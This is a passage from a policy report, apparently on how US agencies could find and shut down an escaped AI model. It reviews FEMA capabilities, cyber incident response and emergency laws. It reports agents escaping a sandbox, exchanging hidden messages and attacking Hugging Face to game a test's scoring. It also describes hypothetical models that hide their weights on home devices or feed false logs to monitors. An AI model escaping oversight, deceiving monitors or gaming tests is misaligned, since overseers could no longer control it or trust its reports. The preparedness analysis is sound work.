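After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush merged crisis management and consequence management on paper. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) treats them as "a single, integrated function" and makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the main federal official for managing domestic incidents. But it left each agency's legal powers unchanged, and the Attorney General kept the lead in investigating terrorism and coordinating the police work to disrupt it. The two jobs also stayed separate in practice. HSToday's *Integrating Preparatory Consequence Management and Law Enforcement Operations During Left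 of Boom* describes FEMA as leading consequence management, while prevention, which some officials still call crisis management, has a separate lead.

The 2003 directive would help with the copied model because the Secretary can coordinate federal resources without waiting for a governor to ask, once more than one federal agency is substantially involved or the president orders it. Bush was also right that the two jobs need joint decisions, since the people hunting for copies might want to disconnect a data centre that hospitals depend on. But a coordinator can only combine abilities that already exist. In 1995 Clinton could give the job of stopping terrorists to an agency that had done it for years, with support from the Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Search Team. The Secretary would have many people trained to help the copied model's victims, but probably very few who were trained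 to find it.

### Testing the federal capabilities on the copied model

FEMA lists 32 core capabilities that the country needs for emergencies. The *National Preparedness Goal* (2015), which FEMA revised slightly in March 2025, sets targets for each and sorts them into five areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Prevention covers only imminent terrorist threats, including attacks under way and any that might follow, while the other four areas cover all hazards. The part of the system most concerned with stopping a cause was therefore written for terrorism, much as GAO had found in 2005 with the older list.

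Suppose the copied model has spread to several hundred rented computers in a dozen countries, damaged the records of several hospitals and caused a power cut across one American state. The verdicts below are this report's own, based on comparing FEMA's definitions and targets with this case. "Covered with changes" means existing staff could do most of the work after some new training, information or agreements. "Not covered" means the government would have to build most of the capability.

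| What the emergency requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass care | Covered | People without power need the same food, water and shelter whatever caused the power cut. |
| Medical care | Covered | Doctors treat the same injuries and illnesses, though some would have to work without computers. |
| Public warning | Covered with changes | Alert systems work for any hazard. Officials would need new advice to give, and a way to prove that messages are genuine in case the model imitates them. |
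| Coordination | Covered with changes | Incident command works for any cause, but agencies would have to agree on who leads the search for copies. |
| Restoring power and communications | Covered with changes | Repair crews know the equipment. They would have to avoid reconnecting machines on which the model could still run. |
| Cybersecurity | Covered with changes | Security staff can defend hospitals and power companies against break-ins. On a rented computer, the model may look like an ordinary customer. |
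| Intelligence | Covered with changes | Agencies already share information about cyber threats, but much of the evidence would be in the records of the developer and the cloud providers. |
| Attribution | Covered with changes | Investigators already analyse digital evidence, though FEMA defines this capability only for terrorism. They would also have to identify the model. |
| Finding copies | Not covered | The targets for searches concern people, cargo, diseases and weapons materials. |
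| Shutting down copies | Not covered | The targets for stopping threats concern terrorists, criminals and weapons materials. None concerns cutting an AI system off from the computers it runs on. |
| Confirming that no copies remain | Not covered | No capability on the list includes checking that a program has gone from every machine. |

Defenders of the general system could dispute the last three verdicts. FEMA defines "interdiction and disruption" as the ability to "delay, divert, intercept, halt, apprehend, or secure threats and/or hazards", which is broad enough to include a rogue AI. The cybersecurity targets also include operations against "malicious actors", and people who take criminals' servers offline would have some of the right skills. So the government might not need a new heading in its list, but it would still need people who had practised this particular task and had the right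 tools and contacts at the cloud providers.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) gives a reason to doubt that responders could improvise. One data centre may run several customers' systems, and the activity of one misbehaving AI is hard to pick out from the rest. He warns that unless responders and local AI firms have prepared, it could be impossible to work out what to shut down in the time available.

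The number of rows under each verdict means little, because anyone could split "medical care" into five capabilities or combine the last three into one. The verdicts also depend on how bad the emergency is. If the model had stayed in a single account and harmed nobody, the first two rows would not matter. If it had cut off power nationwide, officials would still know how to run shelters but might not have enough of them. The *National Preparedness Goal* bases its planning for response and recovery on a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Even disasters that large would usually leave other regions able to send help.

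### How the cause differs from other hazards

The cause of a disaster does not usually react to relief workers, but the copied model might change its behaviour as responders act. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides its weights in pieces on people's home devices before responders contain it. A small program then monitors the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, and restarts the system when they do. This is a possibility to guard against rather than a forecast, because such a system would need access to a great many devices and would probably run very slowly. Terrorists, unlike viruses, can also watch what the authorities do and wait, which is why police keep looking for accomplices after an attack.

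Gruetzemacher separates adversarial cases of loss of control from accidental ones, in which, for example, many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems from one another may be enough to end the emergency. Such an accident is more like a cascading power failure than a terrorist campaign, and automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges could help to stop it.

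Disaster plans also tend to assume that an emergency happens in a particular place. In the 1997 annex, the FBI office responsible for the site runs the joint operations centre, and responders draw perimeters around the danger. Under the 2003 directive, state and local authorities generally have the initial responsibility. The copied model may no longer be running at the developer's office, which is the obvious site. The damage might be in Ohio and the computers in Ireland and Singapore, and the customer account might be in a false name. Epidemics cross borders too, and the *National Preparedness Goal* recognises that their effects are spread across the country, but each patient is in one place at a time, where a local health department can act. A cloud provider's engineers may be the only people able to act on a rented machine, and they may be on another continent.

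An AI system could disrupt the responders' own communications. Jackson gives the example of an AI agent that a local government installs to make its emergency communications more efficient, and which then brings them down. Planners already know that they need backups, because hurricanes and saboteurs also knock out communications. After a storm, a second internet connection may be a good enough backup. But an AI system with access to the network might read messages sent over either connection, or send false ones. Officials would need a way to talk that did not depend on the affected networks, even if it was only a list of telephone numbers and a set of radios. Jackson notes that RAND's exercises on AI crises exposed a lack of such fallbacks.

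Stopping the model might also mean switching off services that relief workers are trying to restore. Gruetzemacher's more drastic measures include shutting down data centres, networks and, as a last resort, the power supply. These could interrupt the delivery of food, water and medicine to far more people than the model had harmed. This conflict is small in ordinary emergencies, and few people object when firefighters cut the power to a burning building. COVID-19 is a better comparison, since governments closed schools and businesses to slow the disease and then had to support the people they had put out of work, although they kept the electricity and the internet on.

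None of these features is unique to AI, but loss of control could combine all four. Governments have usually dealt with other hazards that have these features by keeping specialists, such as epidemiologists for diseases and counter-terrorism police for bombers, alongside the general system. This suggests they will need specialists for AI too, but leaves open whether those specialists should have a separate plan.

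### The argument for resilience

Supporters of general planning can reply that a government can always reduce the harm, even if it can never be sure of stopping the cause. Resilience is the ability to keep essential services going through a disruption and recover quickly afterwards. It is useful whatever the cause, and even if an AI system never escapes.

Jackson makes this argument for AI incidents in general. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex system with tightly connected parts, small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow concluded that some serious accidents in such systems are inevitable. Jackson expects more of them as companies connect AI agents to power grids, supply chains and one another. He recommends limiting how fast agents can act and what they can reach, and keeping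 older or manual ways of running essential services.

The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 shows why this kind of preparation is attractive. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites an estimated cost of about $13 billion. Neither an attack nor AI caused the failure. A hospital that could run on paper records for a few days would have coped better with it, and would also cope better with a criminal attack or the copied model.

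Such a hospital would not need to know which of these had happened. Jackson notes that players in RAND's exercises often had trouble deciding what to do because they could not tell who or what was behind an incident. Most resilience measures work even when nobody knows the cause. This may be their greatest advantage over a dedicated plan, because officials would have to activate that plan, and they might spend the first two days of an AI escape believing that a foreign government was responsible.

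Jackson also thinks that resilience could give a country an economic advantage, even over a rival that develops advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings the leading country benefits worth 100 a year but causes 95 in damage, for a net gain of 5. A second country gets the same technology ten years later, but its damage is 5% lower, at 90.25, so its net gain is 9.75. Its total gain overtakes the leader's about 20 years after the leader started. The 5% comes from Jackson's illustration, and the other figures are invented. The result depends heavily on how large the damage is. If the leader's damage were only 10 a year, the same 5% reduction would take about 1,800 years to make up for the late start. Resilience is therefore a much better investment for a country that expects frequent and costly AI incidents than for one that expects a few small ones.

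Gruetzemacher argues that in the worst cases, leaders may hesitate to shut down networks or data centres because of the harm this would do. If people had stored food and medicine, and hospitals had enough backup power, a shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for a drastic measure at roughly the damage the measure itself would cause.

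Suppose a shutdown would cost $20 billion and would prevent $100 billion in damage if the AI system really was dangerous. Leaders who consider only the average cost should order it if they think the chance of danger is above 20%. If better preparation cut the cost to $5 billion, that threshold would fall to 5%. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence and probably sooner, which would matter a great deal if the system was still spreading. They would also order more unnecessary shutdowns, although each would do less harm.

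This account of how leaders decide is plausible, but Gruetzemacher offers no evidence that they have decided this way in past emergencies. Even if everyone had a month's food, a president might refuse to switch off the internet because being wrong would hurt them politically. Gruetzemacher also calls resilience politically easier than slowing down AI development, yet notes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The further suggestion that resilience could deter an AI system from trying to seize control is even more speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances and prefer waiting to failing.

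American policy has moved towards resilience but dropped the all-hazards label. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for simpler consequence-management plans, especially for catastrophes, and for a federal government that concentrates on events no state can manage alone. An AI escape across several countries would be such an event. But under the strategy, states, companies and households would also pay for more of their own resilience. A household can store food and a hospital can buy a generator, but neither has much reason to pay for a team that traces AI models through foreign data centres.

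Jackson, Gruetzemacher and Quarantelli do not claim that general plans would be enough on their own. Jackson deliberately leaves aside the most extreme outcomes, and he tells state and local governments to check whether they have the authority and the ability to shut off an AI system. Gruetzemacher wants dedicated plans as well as resilience. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* supports investments that would be useful whether or not a new risk appears, but it also warns that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes.

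The two kinds of preparation also support each other. Jackson wants data centres to be able to isolate one customer's AI system without disconnecting everyone else. Responders could then stop a copy with a small fraction of the disruption caused by closing the whole building, so leaders would have less reason to hesitate. Resilience gives responders more time. A hospital with a week's fuel can keep running while they search for the copies, but it will still run out if nobody knows how to find them.

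## Whether a rogue AI is a cyber incident

Officials searching for copies of an AI model would probably turn first to their cybersecurity staff, because the model runs on computers and, like a hacker, acts through networks and uses accounts. The United States already has a plan, lead agencies and a trained workforce for dealing with hackers, so a separate plan for AI would be worth writing only if these left out something important.

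### How the United States handles cyber incidents

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, created the present structure for responding to cyber incidents. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them or the physical systems they control. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so an AI system that broke into a hospital's network on its own initiative would qualify.

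Federal agencies do three jobs at the same time. The FBI leads threat response, which includes collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and finding ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A victim that is a private company normally looks after its own customers, finances and legal duties.

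Threat response and asset response roughly match the crisis management and consequence management of the 1990s. Unlike most of FEMA's capabilities, threat response deals with the cause of an emergency, and it covers more than terrorism.

The agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or other interests. Two participating agencies can request one. The group coordinates the response but gives no agency new powers. According to CNAS (2025), a standing Cyber Response Group meets regularly between crises, and the government formed a coordination group for the SolarWinds breach of 2020.

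The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out these arrangements in more detail, but it dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. CNAS found no final version by November 2025, and Matthews still describes the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The plan includes a severity scale from zero to five. Level three is for incidents that officials expect to measurably affect areas such as public safety, and level five is for imminent threats to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. Level zero covers both insignificant and unconfirmed incidents. The copied model could be at level zero on the first morning because nobody had confirmed its escape.

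Incident responders follow a cycle that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made standard. They prepare, detect and analyse the incident, contain it, remove the intruder, restore the systems and review what happened. NIST reorganised its guide in 2025, but the steps are much the same. CISA's 2021 playbooks turn the cycle into checklists for federal civilian agencies. An agency that found an intruder would identify the affected machines, disconnect them, close the intruder's way in, rebuild the machines and change the passwords.

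This cycle focuses on the victim's network, so the agency succeeds once it removes the intruder, even if the hackers are still active elsewhere. Every hospital could remove the copied model from its own network while the model kept running on rented computers and looking for new targets.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI incidents largely as an extension of cybersecurity. It asked NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies to include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams. It wanted CISA to revise its playbooks to cover AI systems and to require agencies' security chiefs to consult AI officials, including those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main centre of technical expertise on advanced AI. It also called for a centre where companies and agencies could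 share information about AI security threats.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that AI companies help revise the playbooks and join the information-sharing centre. It also recommends regular joint exercises and a way to learn from each incident.

In October 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). These practices are the closest match to what the White House had requested, and their sequence closely follows NIST's cycle for ordinary cyber incidents. A few days earlier, CISA and the NSA had led the writing of voluntary guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test their models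 (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In December, CISA issued guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks and called for faster containment (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

These documents advise organisations on how to protect and repair their own systems. The advice is useful, but companies may ignore it, and it does not settle which agency leads the search for an escaped model. CISA is the obvious candidate for part of that job, yet Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that it was missing from the new White House group on AI. Experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. As part of its own preparations, CISA gave its staff internal guidance in November on major risks, national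 preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

### The argument that cyber response is enough

An AI system needs computers to run on, and networks and accounts to affect anything beyond them. Cybersecurity staff already know how to disconnect computers, block networks and close accounts. On this view, it makes little practical difference whether a person or an AI model sends the commands.

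SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis of the Hugging Face breach, supports this view. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, "not the moves it makes", and recommends familiar measures such as isolating risky code and limiting what each account can do. OpenAI itself concluded in its technical report that groups of AI agents do not "rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make attackers much more capable.

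Treating a rogue AI as a cyber incident also has institutional advantages. Cybersecurity teams deal with real intrusions every day, so their skills don't decay between emergencies, as a dedicated AI team's might. They already have contacts at cloud providers, and their work, like resilience measures, is useful before anyone knows the cause of an incident.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of which it had never meant to release. Working as agents, the models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

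| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in a test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline, and tests resume two days later. |
| 8 July | Agents in new tests reach the internet. |
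| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
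| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the unreleased model and its relatives. |

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system.

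Ordinary cyber response worked well for the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff detected the intrusion, closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials, all without knowing which model they were dealing with. They used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. A government that expects its responders to use AI would need to make similar arrangements in advance.

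The response was much weaker at OpenAI, where the agents originated. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 11 days after the agents reached the internet and about a week after the attack peaked. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Yet some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that the responders who took the compromised service offline on 5 July did not know agents were using it as a message board. By 8 July, agents had built another. OpenAI had cleaned up a damaged server and then launched tens of thousands of new agents, some running the same model.

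Attribution depended on the two companies sharing information. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. If OpenAI had missed the files or kept quiet about them, the FBI might have spent weeks looking for a criminal gang.

The government had a small visible part in the response. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring events. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI*). Federal agencies may have done more in private, but in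 public accounts, the companies and their contractors found the cause of the breach and stopped it.

OpenAI could still switch the models off because they were running on computers it controlled, but this took time. Although it reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using the unreleased family of models, on 29 July it had to shut down another version it had since identified. The attack had faded by then, partly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why so many stopped at once.

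OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. According to Otto, staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. Neither rule would have changed the outcome in June, when staff received an alert, investigated it and advised that the test could continue.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days, but the Australian government took months to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026 and the government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning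 tougher rules for AI.

For about three months, Australian officials could not begin even routine parts of a cyber response, such as checking what the agent had seen. OpenAI presumably controlled the computers its agent ran on and could have switched it off, but the government had no reason to ask. Better monitoring would shorten such a delay when a developer has not noticed what its agent did. If the developer has noticed and kept quiet, the government needs a law requiring developers to report, or its own means of detection. An ordinary cyber plan does not help in either case until someone alerts the government.

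### Why these breaches are weak evidence about an escaped model

Both breaches ended with little lasting damage, but this depended on the developer owning or controlling the machines, knowing which models it had and being able to delete them. Those conditions would be missing in the copied model's case, so the breaches don't show that cyber response would be enough. Responders might have to find the model on a stranger's computer in another country, persuade a reluctant company to disconnect it or prove that no copy remained.

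Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that existing cyber teams could stop an escaped model. The official also expects these teams to manage an incident in which the developer still has control perhaps 95% of the time, whether or not they could stop an escaped model. Success in the easier incident is therefore no evidence about the harder one, and the official's estimate should stay at 50%.

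A failure in an easy case can be more informative than a success. Suppose that teams able to stop an escaped model would overlook a version on the developer's own computers only 10% of the time, while teams unable to stop one would do so 50% of the time. After learning that OpenAI at first overlooked a version, the official should lower the estimated chance that its team could stop an escaped model from 50% to about 17%. These percentages are invented, and the real effect should be smaller because the overlooked version saw little use. But the slow detection and the late discovery of another version are still better evidence of how OpenAI would handle an escape than the eventual success of the shutdown.

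The comparison is also limited because the agents were trying to pass a test and their runs had an end. A model that was trying to keep running might avoid attacks that are easy to detect, spread its copies widely and stay quiet after responders had removed it from one network. The breach is still good evidence that a well-prepared company can remove capable AI agents from its own systems, which would limit the damage from an escaped model even if it didn't stop the model.

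### Objections to relying on cyber response

**Deterrence may not work on a rogue AI.** Governments discourage hackers with arrests, sanctions and the threat of retaliation, which would have little effect on a software program. This matters less than it may seem, because many criminal hackers also live beyond the reach of the police, and investigators disrupt them by seizing their servers instead. There was also a responsible owner in July. The security specialist Cris Thomas told Muncaster that people designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running. The threat of lawsuits and penalties may make developers more careful before an escape and gives them a reason to help afterwards, but it can't restore control of a model that is running elsewhere.

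**Developers hold most of the expertise.** Investigators can often take ordinary malicious software apart to see what it does, but they can't read an AI model's plans from its weights in the same way. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on the company for more than a thousand records of what the agents had done and thought. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They were there by invitation, and a government could not count on being invited.

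Cyber responders have always needed help from software companies, but the conflict of interest is greater when a company's own AI is the attacker. In July, OpenAI was a victim, the source of the attack and the leading expert on the attacker. PPD-41 tells federal responders to generally let victims decide how to notify the public and other companies, which is considerate towards a hospital but risky when the victim's own product caused the breach. CAISI could provide independent expertise, but its budget is only about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026).

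**Duties to report are unclear.** Under PPD-41, the first federal agency to learn of a cyber incident must quickly tell the others, but companies don't have to tell any agency. CNAS found that officials often learn of serious AI incidents only when companies choose to disclose them, and that the government has no oversight of models that companies use only internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would make reporting significant incidents mandatory. California already requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services, but it counts loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging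 Face breach*.

A company that suffers a break-in has its own reasons to report it, as Hugging Face did. But when a model copies itself to a rented computer and harms nobody, the developer may be the only one who knows, and it may prefer to fix the problem quietly.

**Some of the harm may not look like a cyber incident.** PPD-41 covers physical damage that an attacker causes through computers, such as a power cut, and it is meant to work alongside the general preparedness system. But the copied model might not break into anything after its escape. It could rent computers with money it had earned, hire people online who believed they were working for an ordinary business, and try to influence officials. The theft of the weights was a cyber incident, but if the model then pays its bills and attacks no one, a cybersecurity team has very little to detect. Even if the team found the model's account,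 it would need some legal power other than CISA's emergency directives to make the provider close it, because those directives bind federal civilian agencies and not private companies in general.

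## Legal authority to stop a running AI system

An official could start by asking a private cloud provider to close the copied model's account. This would often work, because few companies want to host an escaped AI model and most reserve the right to suspend accounts that break their rules. The law matters when a company refuses, doubts that the request is genuine, or fears that a customer will sue. Congress has not passed a law for this situation, so officials would have to use laws it wrote for hurricanes, wars, foreign enemies and power shortages.

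### What the Stafford Act allows

The Stafford Act lets the president make two kinds of declaration. The president can declare an "emergency" whenever states need federal help to save lives, to protect property or public health, or to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A "major disaster" declaration is narrower, covering only natural catastrophes, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and fires, floods or explosions "regardless of cause". The damage must also be severe enough to justify federal aid.

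The copied model could count as an emergency before it had harmed anyone, because the definition of an emergency covers threats, whatever their cause. Calling it a major disaster would be harder, because a power cut or the loss of a hospital's records is not a fire, flood or explosion. But presidents have read the major disaster definition generously before, as in 2020, when Trump approved declarations for all 50 states over COVID-19 although the definition does not mention disease. Bailey (2021), in *Networking Emergency Response*, argued that Congress should amend the act to deal explicitly with infrastructure that depends on computer networks, and let FEMA develop agreements between states to protect it.

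The president can declare an emergency without a governor's request if the main responsibility for the response is federal. President Clinton did so after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. An AI escape across several states and countries would probably qualify, even if no town were damaged.

A Stafford Act declaration mainly brings money and assistance. The federal government pays at least 75% of eligible costs. The act limits spending to $5 million for each emergency, but the president can exceed this and report to Congress. A declaration gives agencies no new legal powers. FEMA could send generators to a hospital that the copied model had damaged, but it could not order a private data centre to disconnect a customer, hand over its records or shut down. Officials would need another legal authority to stop the model.

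### Four laws that could reach a data centre

People who think existing law is enough usually cite four other statutes that let the government give orders to private companies.

| Law | Trigger | Reach | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president considers an order necessary for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Companies must put the order ahead of other work; the president can also allocate materials, services and facilities | Congress designed it to make companies supply things, not stop |
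| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, 1977) | A declared national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | The president can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The model, the computers and the customer may all be American |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | A proclaimed national emergency for radio; a state or threat of war for communication by wire | The president can close or take over communication facilities | An AI escape is not obviously a threat of war |
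| Federal Power Act, sections 202(c) and 215A | An electricity shortage or similar emergency; or an attack or solar storm that threatens the grid | The energy secretary can give orders to electricity companies | Both powers exist to keep the grid working |

Officials might try to use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority use of all the computers in a data centre, leaving none for the model. This is an indirect way to shut down a model, and a company could argue in court that Congress never intended the act to be used that way. The act may be more useful for getting information. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

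The government has also tried to make the act quicker to use. Policy Risk's *Delegations Adjusted for Faster Defense Act Emergency Responses* (2026) describes a presidential order of March 2026 that lets the secretaries of commerce and energy use the act's special powers independently. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would instead restrict the act. According to the text on the website Bill Sponsor, the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be a minor obstacle in an AI crisis, because the president could declare a national emergency first.

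IEEPA is the law behind most American economic sanctions. If the copied model rented its computers through a company in Singapore, the president could probably forbid American cloud providers to deal with that company. If it rented computers in Ohio under an American name, officials would struggle to show a foreign threat or foreign property. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets presidents "regulate" imports. A cloud company could cite that decision to resist an unusual order.

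The wording of Section 706 comes closest to what officials would want, because it allows the president to close facilities. Most internet traffic travels through cables, so the president would have to rely on the power over wires, which Congress added in January 1942 and tied to war. To use it, the president would have to proclaim that an AI escape was a threat of war, and a court would have to accept that a data centre is a facility "for wire communication".

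The Federal Power Act was also written for a different purpose. Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary order emergency connections and deliveries of electricity. In January 2026 the Energy Department used it during a winter storm so that grid operators could call on backup generators at data centres. This reduced demand on the grid, but the data centres kept running. Section 215A fits better if the copied model is attacking the grid. Once the president has identified a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can issue orders lasting up to 15 days at a time, without a hearing. Lawyers might still dispute whether a program that nobody told to attack can commit a "malicious act", the statute's term for a cyberattack. Section 215A would not apply if the model were damaging only hospital records.

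An order is still possible despite these doubts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, against two of Anthropic's models. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research institute, called this use of export controls unprecedented and the result de facto licensing.

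The government therefore got two models withdrawn from public use without a new law. But Anthropic controlled the models and complied. With the copied model, the developer has no list of users to cut off and no access to the computers the model runs on.

### Whether officials could cut the power

If nobody can disconnect a rogue AI system from the network, someone is likely to suggest switching off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough.

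Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the most precise and least costly at the bottom.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
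| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the company hosting the machines | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

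Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might refuse to act or no longer be able to, the system might have taken over the tools meant to control it, or people might not agree soon enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures may happen together. A capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown, and also send them false monitoring data so that nobody saw a reason to order one.

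Their main example is deliberately less extreme than a threat to civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might ignore legal obstacles. A mid-sized company licenses a powerful model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The resulting agent runs on machines the company leases in a shared data centre. The licence gives the original developer no control over the agent, so the developer cannot shut it down. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. Nobody has a complete list of these credentials, so cancelling the known ones does not shut it out. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, and the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

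Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the building, backup power, and uncertainty over both the law and which institution should act. Locating the agent is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be in many smaller, less visible places. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If the agent's building had two days of fuel, the agent could keep acting for two days even if the electricity company obeyed the order within minutes.

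Colgan and colleagues think that if companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. There is some precedent for doing this quickly. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, and prosecutors might have to explain who committed the crime if no person had told the AI agent to break in.

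Even a court order that is fast enough for an ordinary criminal case might come too late to stop an escaped AI model that is copying itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model starts as a single copy and every copy makes another every six hours. If officials take two days to obtain and carry out an order, they will have to find 256 copies (2⁸). If they have drafted the papers in advance and need only 12 hours, they will have to find four.

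The white paper's conclusion covers only American authority over buildings in the United States, not cooperation between countries. It also assumes that the AI system cannot quickly restart somewhere else. If the system can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work, whatever the law allows. The copied model may be able to move that fast, so better legal authority over electricity would help only if responders found the model early.

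The conclusion is also a legal judgement that officials might choose to test. A president facing a serious threat could give the order first and defend it in court later. But in the medium-sized emergency that Colgan and colleagues describe, an electricity company's lawyers might well advise it to wait.

### The British alternative

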